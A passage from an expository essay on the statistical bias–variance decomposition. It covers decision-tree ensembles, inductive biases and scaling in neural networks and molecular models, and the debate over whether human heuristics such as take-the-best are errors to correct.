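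Bias errors occurred only at the two ends of the diagonal, although the table suggests that statistical bias should be high. No finite tree can represent the diagonal exactly, and with 200 examples the trees approximated it with fairly crude staircases. But the points were spread evenly over the square, so splits on x₁ and x₂ were equally likely, and different trees made errors on different sides of the line. As a result, most trees were right at most points near the line.

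An extreme example shows how complete this cancellation can be. Let x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, and suppose the true rule is that a point belongs to class A if x₁ is greater than x₂. Each tree makes only one split, at a random place, on x₁ half the time and on x₂ the other half. A tree that splits on x₁ at t answers A when x₁ > t, so a share x₁ of these trees answer A. A tree that splits on x₂ answers A when x₂ < t, so a share 1 − x₂ of those do. Over all the trees:

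share answering A = ½x₁ + ½(1 − x₂) = ½ + ½(x₁ − x₂)

This is more than half exactly when x₁ > x₂, so the majority vote is correct everywhere off the line x₁ = x₂ and the statistical bias is zero. Yet every tree misclassifies at least a quarter of the square, and the average tree misclassifies a third.

Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, explain this in general terms for squared error and a family of related measures. They divide a learner's statistical bias (squared, in the case of squared error) into two parts:

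statistical bias = (error of the best rule in the hypothesis space − lowest possible error) + (error of the averaged rule − error of the best rule in the hypothesis space)

The first part can never be negative and depends on the absolute inductive bias. The second can be negative, because the average of many rules may lie outside the hypothesis space and fit better than any rule inside it. For example, Brown and Ali average two trees that each predict a number after one split. The first predicts 6.1 below x = 1.6 and 9 above it, and the second predicts 7 below x = 2.1 and 9.8 above it. Their average has three levels, 6.55, 8 and 9.4, which no tree with a single split can produce. In a simulation with deeper trees, Brown and Ali found that the statistical bias fell to zero even though the best available tree still had some error.

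Low statistical bias therefore does not prove that a learner's hypothesis space suits the problem. It also does little to make a single tree accurate. The average tree made 821 errors on the diagonal boundary and 536 on the other, although fewer of the errors on the diagonal were bias errors.

### Letting trees vote

In a problem with two classes, the bias errors are the points that a majority vote of the trees would get wrong. Someone with 200 separate training sets could therefore reduce the errors on the diagonal from 821 to 177 by growing a tree from each set and taking the majority vote. People usually have only one training set, but they can imitate this procedure with a method called bagging. A program draws 200 examples at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and grows a tree from them. It does this many times, and the trees then vote on each new case.

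Dietterich and Kong tried this with 200 resampled trees on the six-class map, along with other changes to C4.5.

| Method | Average errors | Bias errors | Variance errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| Single tree, pruned | 2,942 | 1,927 | 1,015 |
| Vote over resampled trees | 2,648 | 2,067 | 581 |
| Vote over trees with randomized splits | 2,627 | 1,772 | 855 |
| Separate votes on 32 two-class problems | 2,407 | 1,562 | 845 |

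Voting over resampled trees cut the variance errors by 44% but added 279 bias errors, so the total fell by only 7%. One likely reason for the extra bias errors is that a resample contains only about 126 different examples, and C4.5 has more statistical bias when it learns from less data. Randomizing the splits avoids this loss of data. The program trains every tree on the whole training set and chooses at random among the 20 best splits at each step.

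Pruning, which removes branches supported by few examples, is a traditional way to reduce variance. In this experiment, it hardly reduced the variance errors, and it increased the bias errors by a larger amount.

The last method in the table recodes the six classes as 32 yes-or-no questions, grows 200 resampled trees for each, and picks the class whose code best matches the 32 answers. It reduced both kinds of error but had to consult 6,400 trees for every point. It still made more errors than the plain nearest-neighbor learner, whose inductive bias suited the sloping boundaries better.

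Voting also helped on real data. In 1995, Dietterich and Kong reported that voting over randomized trees identified 4,000 printed letters without error, but Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, could not reproduce this result and never found out why. In the later study, single trees misclassified 12.3% of the letters, votes over resampled trees 5.5% and votes over randomized trees 2.9%. Over 33 tasks, the vote over resampled trees was significantly better than a single tree on 11 and never significantly worse. When Dietterich mislabeled 20% of the examples in nine of the tasks, the vote over resampled trees still beat a single tree on seven and tied on two.

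Voting can reduce statistical bias too, if the randomization changes which rules the program finds. Liu and Mazumder studied random forests, which resample the data and also restrict each split to a random subset of the features. They invented a problem in which the value to predict rises steadily with x₁ but drops sharply in a narrow strip where x₂ is between 0.6 and 0.65. Isolating the strip takes two splits on x₂, and the first achieves little by itself, so a greedy program tends to split on x₁ instead and miss the strip. The program finds the strip more often when x₁ is sometimes unavailable. The forest's mean squared error on new data was 0.029, compared with 0.046 for ordinary resampled trees, and Liu and Mazumder attribute the improvement to lower statistical bias as well as lower variance. A tree can easily represent the strip, so the statistical bias here comes from the order in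 which the program searches.

### Rival definitions for classifiers

One objection to all these counts is that another definition would divide the same errors differently. Brain and Webb (2002), in *The Need for Low Bias Algorithms in Classification Learning*, list five definitions and adopt Kohavi and Wolpert's because it seemed the most common in experiments. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Survival Analysis Problems* (2011) gives the terms of that definition, which compare the probabilities of the true labels with those of the learner's predictions. With two classes and correct labels, the squared statistical bias for a case is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the learner misclassifies the case.

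| Trees that get the point wrong | Dietterich and Kong: bias, variance | Kohavi and Wolpert: squared bias, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.21 |
| 49% | 0, 0.49 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| 51% | 1, −0.49 | 0.26, 0.25 |
| 80% | 1, −0.20 | 0.64, 0.16 |

Dietterich and Kong's division changes abruptly when p passes one half, and their variance can be negative, which Kohavi and Wolpert criticized. Kohavi and Wolpert's own definition is smoother, but Domingos points out in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* that it can assign bias to the best possible rule. If identical emails are spam 70% of the time, the best rule always answers "spam", yet their formula gives it a squared bias of 0.09.

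No definition can avoid every such problem. In *Bias-variance decompositions*, Heskes (2025) calls a decomposition clean if the statistical bias depends on the predictions only through one central prediction, the variance does not depend on the true labels, and the parts add up to the expected error. He proves that only one family of error measures allows a clean decomposition. This family includes squared error but not the count of wrong answers.

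Counting fails because it makes the variance depend on the truth. Suppose 80% of the trees answer A and 20% answer B, and take A as the central prediction. If the truth is A, the bias is 0 and the error rate is 0.2, so the variance must be 0.2. If the truth is B, the bias is 1 and the error rate is 0.8, so the variance must be −0.2. Choosing B as the central prediction only changes the two variances to −0.8 and 0.8.

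Domingos gives up simple addition instead. For any measure of error, he defines the main prediction as the one with the smallest average error relative to all the learner's predictions. Under squared error this is the mean, and when answers are simply right or wrong it is the most common answer. Statistical bias is the error of the main prediction compared with the best possible one, and variance is the average error of the individual predictions compared with the main one. Variance can then never be negative. With two classes and correct labels, the error rate at each point is:

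variance, if the main prediction is right

1 − variance, if the main prediction is wrong

Disagreement among the trees therefore adds errors where the majority is right and removes errors where the majority is wrong. Domingos suggests that this helps explain why unstable learners such as decision trees classify so well. The benefit is smaller with many classes, because a tree that disagrees with a wrong majority may pick another wrong class.

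For two classes, the arithmetic is the same as Dietterich and Kong's, but the interpretation differs. Their 644 variance errors on the diagonal are a net figure, the errors that disagreement added minus the errors it removed. Some disagreement may also have canceled out among the trees with at least 25 examples per leaf, so their 195 variance errors need not mean that they nearly always agreed. The total errors are the same under every definition, so the comparisons between learners are more reliable than the exact division into bias and variance.

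Domingos also tested C4.5 on 30 real data sets with different limits on the number of levels in the tree. The textbook pattern, in which a tree of intermediate size makes the fewest errors, appeared in only 10 of them. A single split was best in 6, and trees with no limit were best in 14.

The effect of more data also differs between studies. On Dietterich and Kong's six-class map, larger training sets reduced C4.5's bias errors while its variance stayed high. Brain and Webb trained five learners, four of them based on C4.5, on seven large data sets. In 28 of 35 comparisons, statistical bias became a larger share of the error as the training sets grew. The different definitions may explain part of the difference in results, and noise may explain more. Dietterich and Kong's labels were all correct, while real data contain cases that no rule can predict. Brain and Webb divided the whole error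 into bias and variance, so these unavoidable errors probably counted mostly as bias and would make up a larger share of the total as variance fell.

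## Neural networks: built-in assumptions, training preferences and the amount of data

A decision-tree program tries small trees before large ones, so its inductive bias is easy to state. A neural network's inductive bias is harder to find because it comes from several places. A network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which often outnumber the training examples. Training usually starts with random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them a little in the direction that lowers the error on the examples.

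### Where the inductive bias lies

Some of a neural network's inductive bias is in its architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations that uses the weights. A layer that turns one image of 32 by 32 pixels into another of the same size needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights if every output pixel can depend on every input pixel. A convolutional layer can instead compute each output pixel from the 5-by-5 patch around it, using the same 25 weights everywhere. Such a layer has two absolute inductive biases, because it cannot relate distant pixels or treat one part of the image differently from another.

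If an image shifts, the output of a convolutional layer shifts with it. This property is called equivariance, while an output that does not change at all is called invariant. A model of a molecule should have both properties under rotation, because rotating the molecule leaves its energy the same and rotates the forces on its atoms.

A penalty on the weights, as in ridge regression, gives a relative inductive bias. Wilson describes a polynomial in which the penalty on each coefficient grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, even if the polynomial includes the 150th power.

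Engineers can also teach a network a symmetry by training it on transformed copies of the data. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many versions of each structure a model of atoms would need to learn a symmetry. Mirror symmetry takes two, and rotations take about 20,000, many of which a large data set already supplies. Learning that the order in which 30 neighboring atoms are listed doesn't matter would take 30! versions, or about 3 × 10³². Even networks called "unconstrained" therefore almost always have this last symmetry built in.

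The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that learning algorithms can have inductive biases separate from those of the hypotheses.

### Two weights and one observation

The smallest example of a training preference has two weights and a single observation, w₁ + w₂ = 2. Every pair on that line fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−5, 7). Gradient descent reduces the squared error (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², which has the same slope, 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2), with respect to either weight. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.1, the weights are:

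(0, 0) → (0.4, 0.4) → (0.64, 0.64) → (0.784, 0.784) → … → (1, 1)

Each step changes both weights equally, so they stay equal. Of all the pairs that fit, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, although the error formula doesn't penalize large weights. The preference for this pair comes from the starting point and the way gradient descent updates the weights. Starting from (1, −1), it would end at (2, 0).

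Suppose the true weights are (2, 0) and the observation has no noise. Every repetition of the experiment returns (1, 1), so the statistical bias is (−1, +1), the variance is zero and the total squared error is 2. Repeating the observation doesn't reduce the error, but adding a different one, w₁ − w₂ = 2, would determine both weights, and the preference would no longer affect the result. If the true weights were (1, 1) instead, the statistical bias would be zero even without the second observation.

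Random starting weights add variance. Training ends at (1 + r, 1 − r), where r is half the initial difference between the weights. If the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance τ², each final weight has variance τ²/2, even though the data are always the same.

### Why a huge hypothesis space can have low variance

Adding weights to a learner does not always increase its variance, contrary to the usual advice, once it has enough weights to fit the data in many ways. A calculation with linear regression shows this.

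Suppose there are 20 training examples and many features, all independent with a standard normal distribution. Only the first five affect the answer. The squares of their true coefficients add up to 10, and the noise has variance 1. A learner uses the first d features and runs gradient descent from zero until it stops improving. With fewer than 20 features, this gives ordinary least squares. With more than 20, it fits every example exactly and returns the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Standard results for normal data give:

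from 5 to 18 features: squared statistical bias = 0, variance = d/(19 − d)

22 features or more: squared statistical bias = 10(1 − 20/d)², variance = 20/(d − 21) + 10(20/d)(1 − 20/d)

| Features | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 22 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 |
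| 1,000 | 9.6 | 0.2 | 9.8 |

The variance is highest when the number of features is close to the number of examples. The learner then has almost no choice of solution and needs very large weights to match the noise. With 1,000 features, infinitely many solutions fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise thinly over all the features. Its variance is lower than if the learner used only the five relevant features. We can therefore infer little about variance from the size of a hypothesis space unless we also know how strongly the learner prefers some hypotheses to others.

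In this example the preference is strong but wrong. It spreads the true signal over useless features as well as useful ones, so the statistical bias grows and the total error never returns to 0.36. Extra features help more if each carries some information. In Wilson's linear example, every feature is the correct answer plus independent noise, and the error keeps falling beyond the peak as he adds features.

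In double descent, a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. A 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues made the pattern famous, but Wilson traces it back to at least 1989.

### Measurements on real networks

In 1992, Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance", and textbooks repeated the claim. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues noticed that the 1992 experiments with networks did not support the claim. They trained 50 networks of each width on resampled versions of several data sets, mostly images, and found that statistical bias and variance both fell as the networks widened. This happened even with only 100 training images of handwritten digits.

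They also split the variance into two parts. One part, like the τ²/2 in the two-weight example, is the variation between networks trained on the same data with different random choices, such as starting weights. It fell with width once the networks were large. The other part is the variation between training sets that remains after averaging over those random choices. It rose slowly and then leveled off. In a later thesis, *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), Neal accepts that the traditional tradeoff holds for many other methods, including nearest neighbors and kernel regression.

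Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found a slightly different pattern. They divided 50,000 small color photographs into halves, trained a convolutional network on each half, and did this for three random divisions at every width. Statistical bias fell steadily as width increased, while variance rose and then fell. They point out that the plots of Neal and colleagues show the same early rise in variance.

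The relative sizes of squared statistical bias and variance explain why double descent appears in some experiments and not in others. In the main experiment of Yang and colleagues, squared bias was much larger than variance, so the total error fell steadily. When they replaced some training labels with random ones, the peak in variance grew until the total error rose and fell with it.

They also worked out a simple case exactly. A linear network has d inputs, and a random first layer combines them into p hidden units. Only the second layer learns, from practically unlimited data and with a very small penalty. If γ = p/d is at most 1:

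squared statistical bias = (1 − γ)²

variance = γ(1 − γ)

The variance is highest when there are half as many hidden units as inputs. Because the data are unlimited, all of the variance comes from the random first layer. With very few hidden units, the network always predicts values close to zero, and with as many hidden units as inputs, it can recover the true function whatever the first layer is.

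Depth had a different effect from width. In the main comparison, deeper networks had less statistical bias and slightly more variance.

### Wilson's case for preferences over restrictions

Wilson prefers soft inductive biases to restrictions, which he considers unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because real data may follow an assumption only approximately.

His main theoretical support is a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for n independent examples:

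true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

P is the weight the learner gave the chosen rule before seeing the data. The bound depends on this weight, not on how many other rules were available. In the earlier email example, with 20 features and 1,000 training examples, the square root is 11.2 percentage points at 95% confidence if the learner gives equal weight to the 3²⁰ conjunctions and none to anything else. If it moves half of the weight to all the other possible concepts, the square root for a conjunction rises only to 11.3 points, so allowing every concept barely loosens the bound when a conjunction fits.

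In Wilson's experiments on three curve-fitting problems, his penalized polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as the same polynomial without the penalty and a polynomial of degree 2, for every amount of data. He also cites a 2021 method by Finzi and colleagues that gives a network a preference for a symmetry without enforcing it. The method often worked as well as a strict constraint when the symmetry was exact and much better when it was only approximate.

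The opposing view, which Wilson calls mainstream, is that networks need a new theory of generalization. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks that classify photographs well can also fit completely random labels. Older theories measure a learner by how well it can fit random labels, so they could not explain why these networks predicted anything correctly. In 2021, the same researchers maintained that nobody had found a precise measure by which such networks are simple.

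Wilson replies that compressed file size is such a measure. A network that takes few bits to store gets a large P in the guarantee. One such bound limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on a standard set of photographs. This is a good answer to the claim that no measure exists, but it doesn't explain why training finds compressible networks. Wilson suggests that they occupy most of the space of weights that fit the data and that this effect is stronger in larger networks, though he calls the reason an open question.

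He also doubts that the training procedure is essential. In one study, researchers drew random weights until they found some that fit the training data, and the resulting networks made predictions competitive with those of trained ones. The two-weight example is consistent with this. If someone drew pairs of weights from a bell curve centered on zero and kept those that fit, the average of the kept pairs would also be (1, 1).

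### When fitting noise does harm

When some training labels are incorrect and the learner fits every label anyway, strengthening a correct inductive bias can reduce statistical bias but increase variance. Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Strong inductive biases provably prevent harmless interpolation*. The result is an exception to Dietterich and Kong's table for learners such as decision trees, which associates a strong inductive bias with low variance.

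Their theorem covers kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between examples, with a convolutional measure of similarity. A smaller filter is a stronger inductive bias toward rules that depend on nearby inputs. In their illustration, the true answer is the product of two neighboring inputs, the number of examples n grows like the square of the number of inputs d, and the filter size grows like d^β. The noise variance shrinks like n^(−0.3). Putting three values of β into their formulas gives these rates:

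| β | Squared statistical bias | Variance | Total error, fitting all the noise | Total error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (small filter) | n^(−0.70) | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.475) |
| 0.6 | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.40) | n^(−0.40) |
| 0.9 (large filter) | n^(−0.10) | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.10) | n^(−0.10) |

With a small filter, a penalty that keeps the learner from fitting all the noise improves the rate. With a large filter, no ridge penalty improves the rate, so in that sense fitting the noise is harmless. But the large filter has the slowest rate in the table because its statistical bias shrinks slowly. The best combination is a small filter, which is the stronger inductive bias, with a penalty.

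Experiments with networks gave the same result. Aerni and colleagues trained convolutional networks to tell small crosses from small circles, using 200 images with 20% of the labels flipped. Stopping training early helped most with small filters, and the advantage disappeared as filter size increased. At the best stopping point, the small-filter networks had fitted none of the wrong labels, while the large-filter networks had fitted all of them.

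They found a similar pattern with 7,680 satellite photographs, controlling the inductive bias by adding rotated copies. Every copy of a mislabeled photograph had the same wrong label. This suggests why a strong inductive bias makes noise more harmful, since fitting one wrong label changes the predictions for every orientation of the image. A network with a weaker inductive bias can fit the mistake with a more local change.

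### Images: convolution at matched compute

With enough data, a network might learn a structure that engineers could have built in. If building it in still helps, it may reduce the error by a constant factor or make the error shrink at a faster rate, as with the estimators for the bus and the density curve.

Image recognition at first seemed to favor less built-in structure. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. After training on about 300 million images, vision transformers needed between a quarter and half as much computation as ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, to reach the same average performance on five data sets. Hybrids of the two designs did slightly better than pure transformers when computation was limited, but this advantage disappeared for larger models.

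That comparison also mixed the effect of convolution with other differences in design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that an updated convolutional network performed as well as or better than transformers of similar size, even after training on a large data set. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on a collection of about four billion images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. The networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with comparable amounts of computation, and the best one reached 90.4% accuracy on the ImageNet test. At this scale, convolution neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt performance.

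One reason may be that transformers learn much of the same structure. Wilson reports that trained transformers can be closer to exact shift equivariance than convolutional networks, which lose some equivariance when they reduce an image's resolution.

### Physical and molecular data: a better constant or a better rate

Physical symmetries are often exact, so building them into a model need not cause statistical bias. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two kinds of transformer to predict how rigid objects move and collide. One kind had the symmetries under rotations, shifts and reflections built in exactly, and the other had to learn them. The data contained 400,000 simulated scenes of 96 time steps each.

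The error shrank in proportion to C^(−0.236) for the equivariant transformer and C^(−0.268) for the plain one, where C is the amount of computation. The 95% confidence intervals for the exponents' magnitudes, 0.212 to 0.267 and 0.213 to 0.284, overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that the rates differ. The equivariant transformer's error was about half as large throughout, which reflects a smaller constant factor. At its own rate, the plain transformer would need roughly 13 times as much computation to halve its error. This overstates the practical advantage, because the computation counts are theoretical and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

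Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of data while keeping computation fixed. The equivariant transformer did much better with few scenes, but the plain one caught up when it trained on randomly transformed copies of the scenes for thousands of passes through the data.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* that symmetry did change the rate. They trained networks on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. A larger exponent in the table means a faster rate.

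| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent for data | Exponent for computation | Reduction in error from 10 times more computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | learns it from examples | 0.31 | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | more detailed geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.75 | 0.403 | 60% |

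These networks differ in more than their symmetry, so the table alone can't show that symmetry caused the improvement. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison within one design, eSEN, where making the geometric quantities more detailed also raised the exponent for computation.

The size of the effect is hard to explain. A molecule of ten atoms has 30 coordinates, and ignoring its orientation removes only three. In Stone's formula for estimating a smooth curve, going from 30 dimensions to 27 raises the exponent for the squared error from 0.118 to 0.129, while the table's exponent for data more than doubles. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh accept that no theory yet accounts for this.

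They also tested a soft version of the symmetry by penalizing the plain network's errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. Its exponent for computation stayed at about 0.14, and training took six times as much computation. This result is evidence against Wilson's claim that restrictions are unnecessary, although they tested only one kind of penalty on one kind of network. Brehmer and colleagues' result for transformed copies is compatible with this one, because they measured the benefit when data were scarce but computation was not.

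Newer results are more favorable to plain networks. Bigi and colleagues report that networks without built-in rotational symmetry can be faster and more accurate than constrained ones after training on large data sets, though they often need more passes through the data. The review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) describes the choice between the two as still under debate.

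The way researchers choose their data may explain some of the disagreement. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, trained three networks that predict energies and forces in materials on 10,000 to 1.16 million atomic structures. PET, which has no built-in rotational symmetry, performed best. When they changed only how they selected the training structures, each network's largest scaling exponent was 1.6 to 2 times its smallest, so an exponent measured on one collection may not carry over to another. The equivariant network, MACE, usually beat M3GNet, which uses only invariant quantities. But MACE did worse with 10,000 structures when the selection spread them evenly over chemical formulas or combinations of elements, even though people most expect built-in structure to help on small data sets.

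## Human judgement: whether a useful bias is still a mistake

People get their built-in assumptions from evolution and experience, whereas engineers choose many of a neural network's. Since the 1970s, psychologists have mostly treated the human assumptions as faults. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people's answers regularly broke the rules of logic or probability. The two psychologists traced many of these errors, known as cognitive biases, to mental rules of thumb called heuristics.

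Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, defend rules of thumb using the decomposition of error into squared statistical bias, variance and noise. They argue that a rule that ignores some information can predict better than a method that uses all of it, because the rule's predictions vary less from sample to sample. They argue that this can happen even when gathering information and calculating take no effort.

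### Take-the-best

Their main example is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The person knows some yes-or-no facts about each city, called cues. The rule, take-the-best, has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Choose the city for which that cue points to a larger population.

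A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities that have different values for that cue. Suppose a person learns the cue order from five cities, listed here from largest to smallest.

| City | Capital | Major-league soccer team | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | no | no | yes |
| D | no | yes | yes |
| E | no | no | no |

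Being the capital separates A from the other four cities and gives the right answer each time, so its validity is 4/4. Having a soccer team gives the right answer for 5 of the 6 pairs in which only one city has a team, and having a university does so for 4 of the 6 pairs in which only one city has a university. To compare B with C, the person first checks whether either is the capital, which doesn't separate them, and then whether either has a soccer team, which only B does. She correctly answers B without considering that C has a university. The rule gives the right answer for eight of the ten pairs.

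Take-the-best gives the same answers as a weighted sum in which each cue outweighs all the later ones together, such as 4 points for being the capital, 2 for having a team and 1 for having a university. A person using take-the-best has to learn only the order of the cues, while multiple regression estimates a separate weight for each.

### The contest with regression

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the methods on 20 problems, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. They also tried tallying, which counts the cues in favor of each option and gives them equal weight.

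| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |

Regression fitted the old data best but predicted the new data worst. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences to guess the result. Experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody guessed that take-the-best would win.

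A 2003 study by Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best on comparing city populations against stronger competing methods, including a neural network, nearest neighbor and the tree program C4.5. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training set contained up to 40% of the cities, but did worse than they did with more data. Brighton later pointed out that the test had included the training cities, which rewards memorizing. When he tested only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size.

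These results are good evidence that ignoring cues can improve predictions, but weaker evidence that it is the best remedy for noisy weights. Ordinary regression is easy to outperform when data are scarce, and ridge regression also reduces variance while still using every cue.

Investors face a similar problem. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for work on the best way to divide money among investments, but he split his own retirement savings equally. One study compared equal division with 14 sophisticated methods on seven investment problems. Those methods estimated their settings from ten years of stock data. Equal division ranked first on one measure of risk-adjusted return and fifth on another, and none of the other methods consistently earned more.

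### Which kind of bias take-the-best has

As Collins, in *Model complexity*, explains, a model with equal weights, such as tallying, has statistical bias but varies less than multiple regression.

Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. In the five-city example, the capital cue settles four pairs. Four of the remaining pairs differ on the soccer-team cue, which is right for three of them, so its validity falls from 5/6 to 3/4. The greedy version accounts for overlap between cues but estimates their validities from fewer pairs.

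They tested take-the-best and its greedy version in two artificial environments where they knew the truth. Take-the-best predicted better in one, and the greedy version predicted better in the other, where the cues were uncorrelated. Take-the-best had no statistical bias in either environment, and variance explained almost all of the difference in performance.

The paper's subtitle is *Why Biased Minds Make Better Inferences*, but in these tests take-the-best had lower variance without any added statistical bias. The comparison with ridge regression is therefore misleading, although the heuristic may still be a good one. Its bias is an inductive one, the assumption that overlap between cues is safe to ignore. Gigerenzer and Brighton call this assumption a bet and accept that it can fail.

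### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks that people who defend cognitive biases as a bias-variance tradeoff are confusing two meanings of "bias". Statisticians accept a statistical bias when they cannot learn its direction and size well enough to remove it. As in the batting averages example, estimating the bias from the same noisy data and subtracting it brings the noise back. Psychological experiments, by contrast, can show which way people tend to err, and people can then adjust their judgements. Yudkowsky therefore considers a known cognitive bias an error to correct.

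He gives a similar answer to the example of an artillery officer who deliberately fires beyond the target, because a large error in a known direction is easier to correct than a small one in an unknown direction. The officer's decision is skewed, but he correctly believes that the shell will land too far away. The method would fail if he were wrong about where he was aiming.

Whether a correction is worthwhile depends on how much evidence there is about the error. Suppose a manager's forecasts of how long projects will take have the same statistical bias b and variance v every time, and the errors are independent. She averages her errors on m past projects and subtracts that average from her next forecast. The mean squared errors are:

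without the correction: b² + v

with the correction: v + v/m

The correction helps if m, the number of past projects she estimates it from, is greater than v/b², where b is the average error of her forecasts and v is the variance of those errors. If her forecasts are 2 days too short on average, with a standard deviation of 6 days, she needs more than 9 past projects. Her mean squared error is 40 without the correction, and it rises to 48 if she uses 3 projects but falls to 37 if she uses 36.

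Yudkowsky is therefore right about errors that have consistently gone in the same direction over a long record. Gigerenzer and Brighton have the better case when the record is short or the direction of the error changes between problems. Take-the-best gets some pairs of cities wrong, but without further evidence its user doesn't know which answers to reverse.

An experiment that uses unusual cases can also make a useful bias look like one that needs correcting. In 1973, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Two thirds of the participants answered "first" for most of the five, but all five are more common as the third letter. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that most consonants are more common as the first letter, so these five are unusual. Someone who learned from the experiment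 to answer "third" would do worse on consonants in general.

To settle a particular case, researchers need problems with known answers that resemble the ones people will meet. They can measure the error on some of these problems and check whether correcting for it improves judgements on the rest. A person can make such a correction without losing the habit, just as someone who has measured the lines in an optical illusion and found them equal still sees them as unequal.

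### Overconfident and underconfident at once

Even the direction of some cognitive biases depends on how researchers analyze the answers. Studies of how people revise their opinions generally found that people were underconfident, stating probabilities too cautiously. Studies of calibration, which check how often people are right when they state a given probability, generally found overconfidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and showed that the same data could produce both results.

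The difference comes from how the researchers grouped cases before averaging, as with the factory's coins. Opinion-revision researchers took cases with the same true probability and averaged the probabilities people stated, while calibration researchers took cases with the same stated probability and checked how often people were right.

A hypothetical weather forecaster shows how both results can arise. Over 500 days, the true chance of rain is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on 100 days each. She always knows the true chance, and four times out of five she states it. The rest of the time she slips and states one of the five numbers at random.

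| Chance of rain | Average forecast when this is the true chance | How often it rains when this is the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 30% | 34% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% |

On the 100 days when the true chance is 90%, we expect her to say 90% on 84 days and each of the other numbers on 4. Her average forecast on those days is 82%, so she looks underconfident. When she says 90%, the true chance is 90% on 84 days out of 100 and each of the other values on 4. It rains on 82% of those days, so she also looks overconfident. Erev and colleagues reproduced both effects with a model of the same general kind, in which random error disturbs people's true judgements.

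The forecaster is neither timid nor boastful, so neither column should be read as showing a character trait. But the errors are real, and a listener who hears only the forecast can reduce them by correcting for overconfidence. Moving every forecast a fifth of the way toward 50%, so that 90% becomes 82%, lowers the mean squared error from 320 to 288, in squared percentage points. Stretching the forecasts away from 50% until their average is right for each true chance removes the statistical bias but raises the error to 450.

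Random slips may not explain all the overconfidence that psychologists find. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) is a critique of Erev and colleagues, published in the same journal. Researchers could ask people the same questions twice, estimate the noise from the differences between their answers, and calculate how much overconfidence the noise alone would cause. Any overconfidence beyond that amount would be evidence of a systematic tendency.

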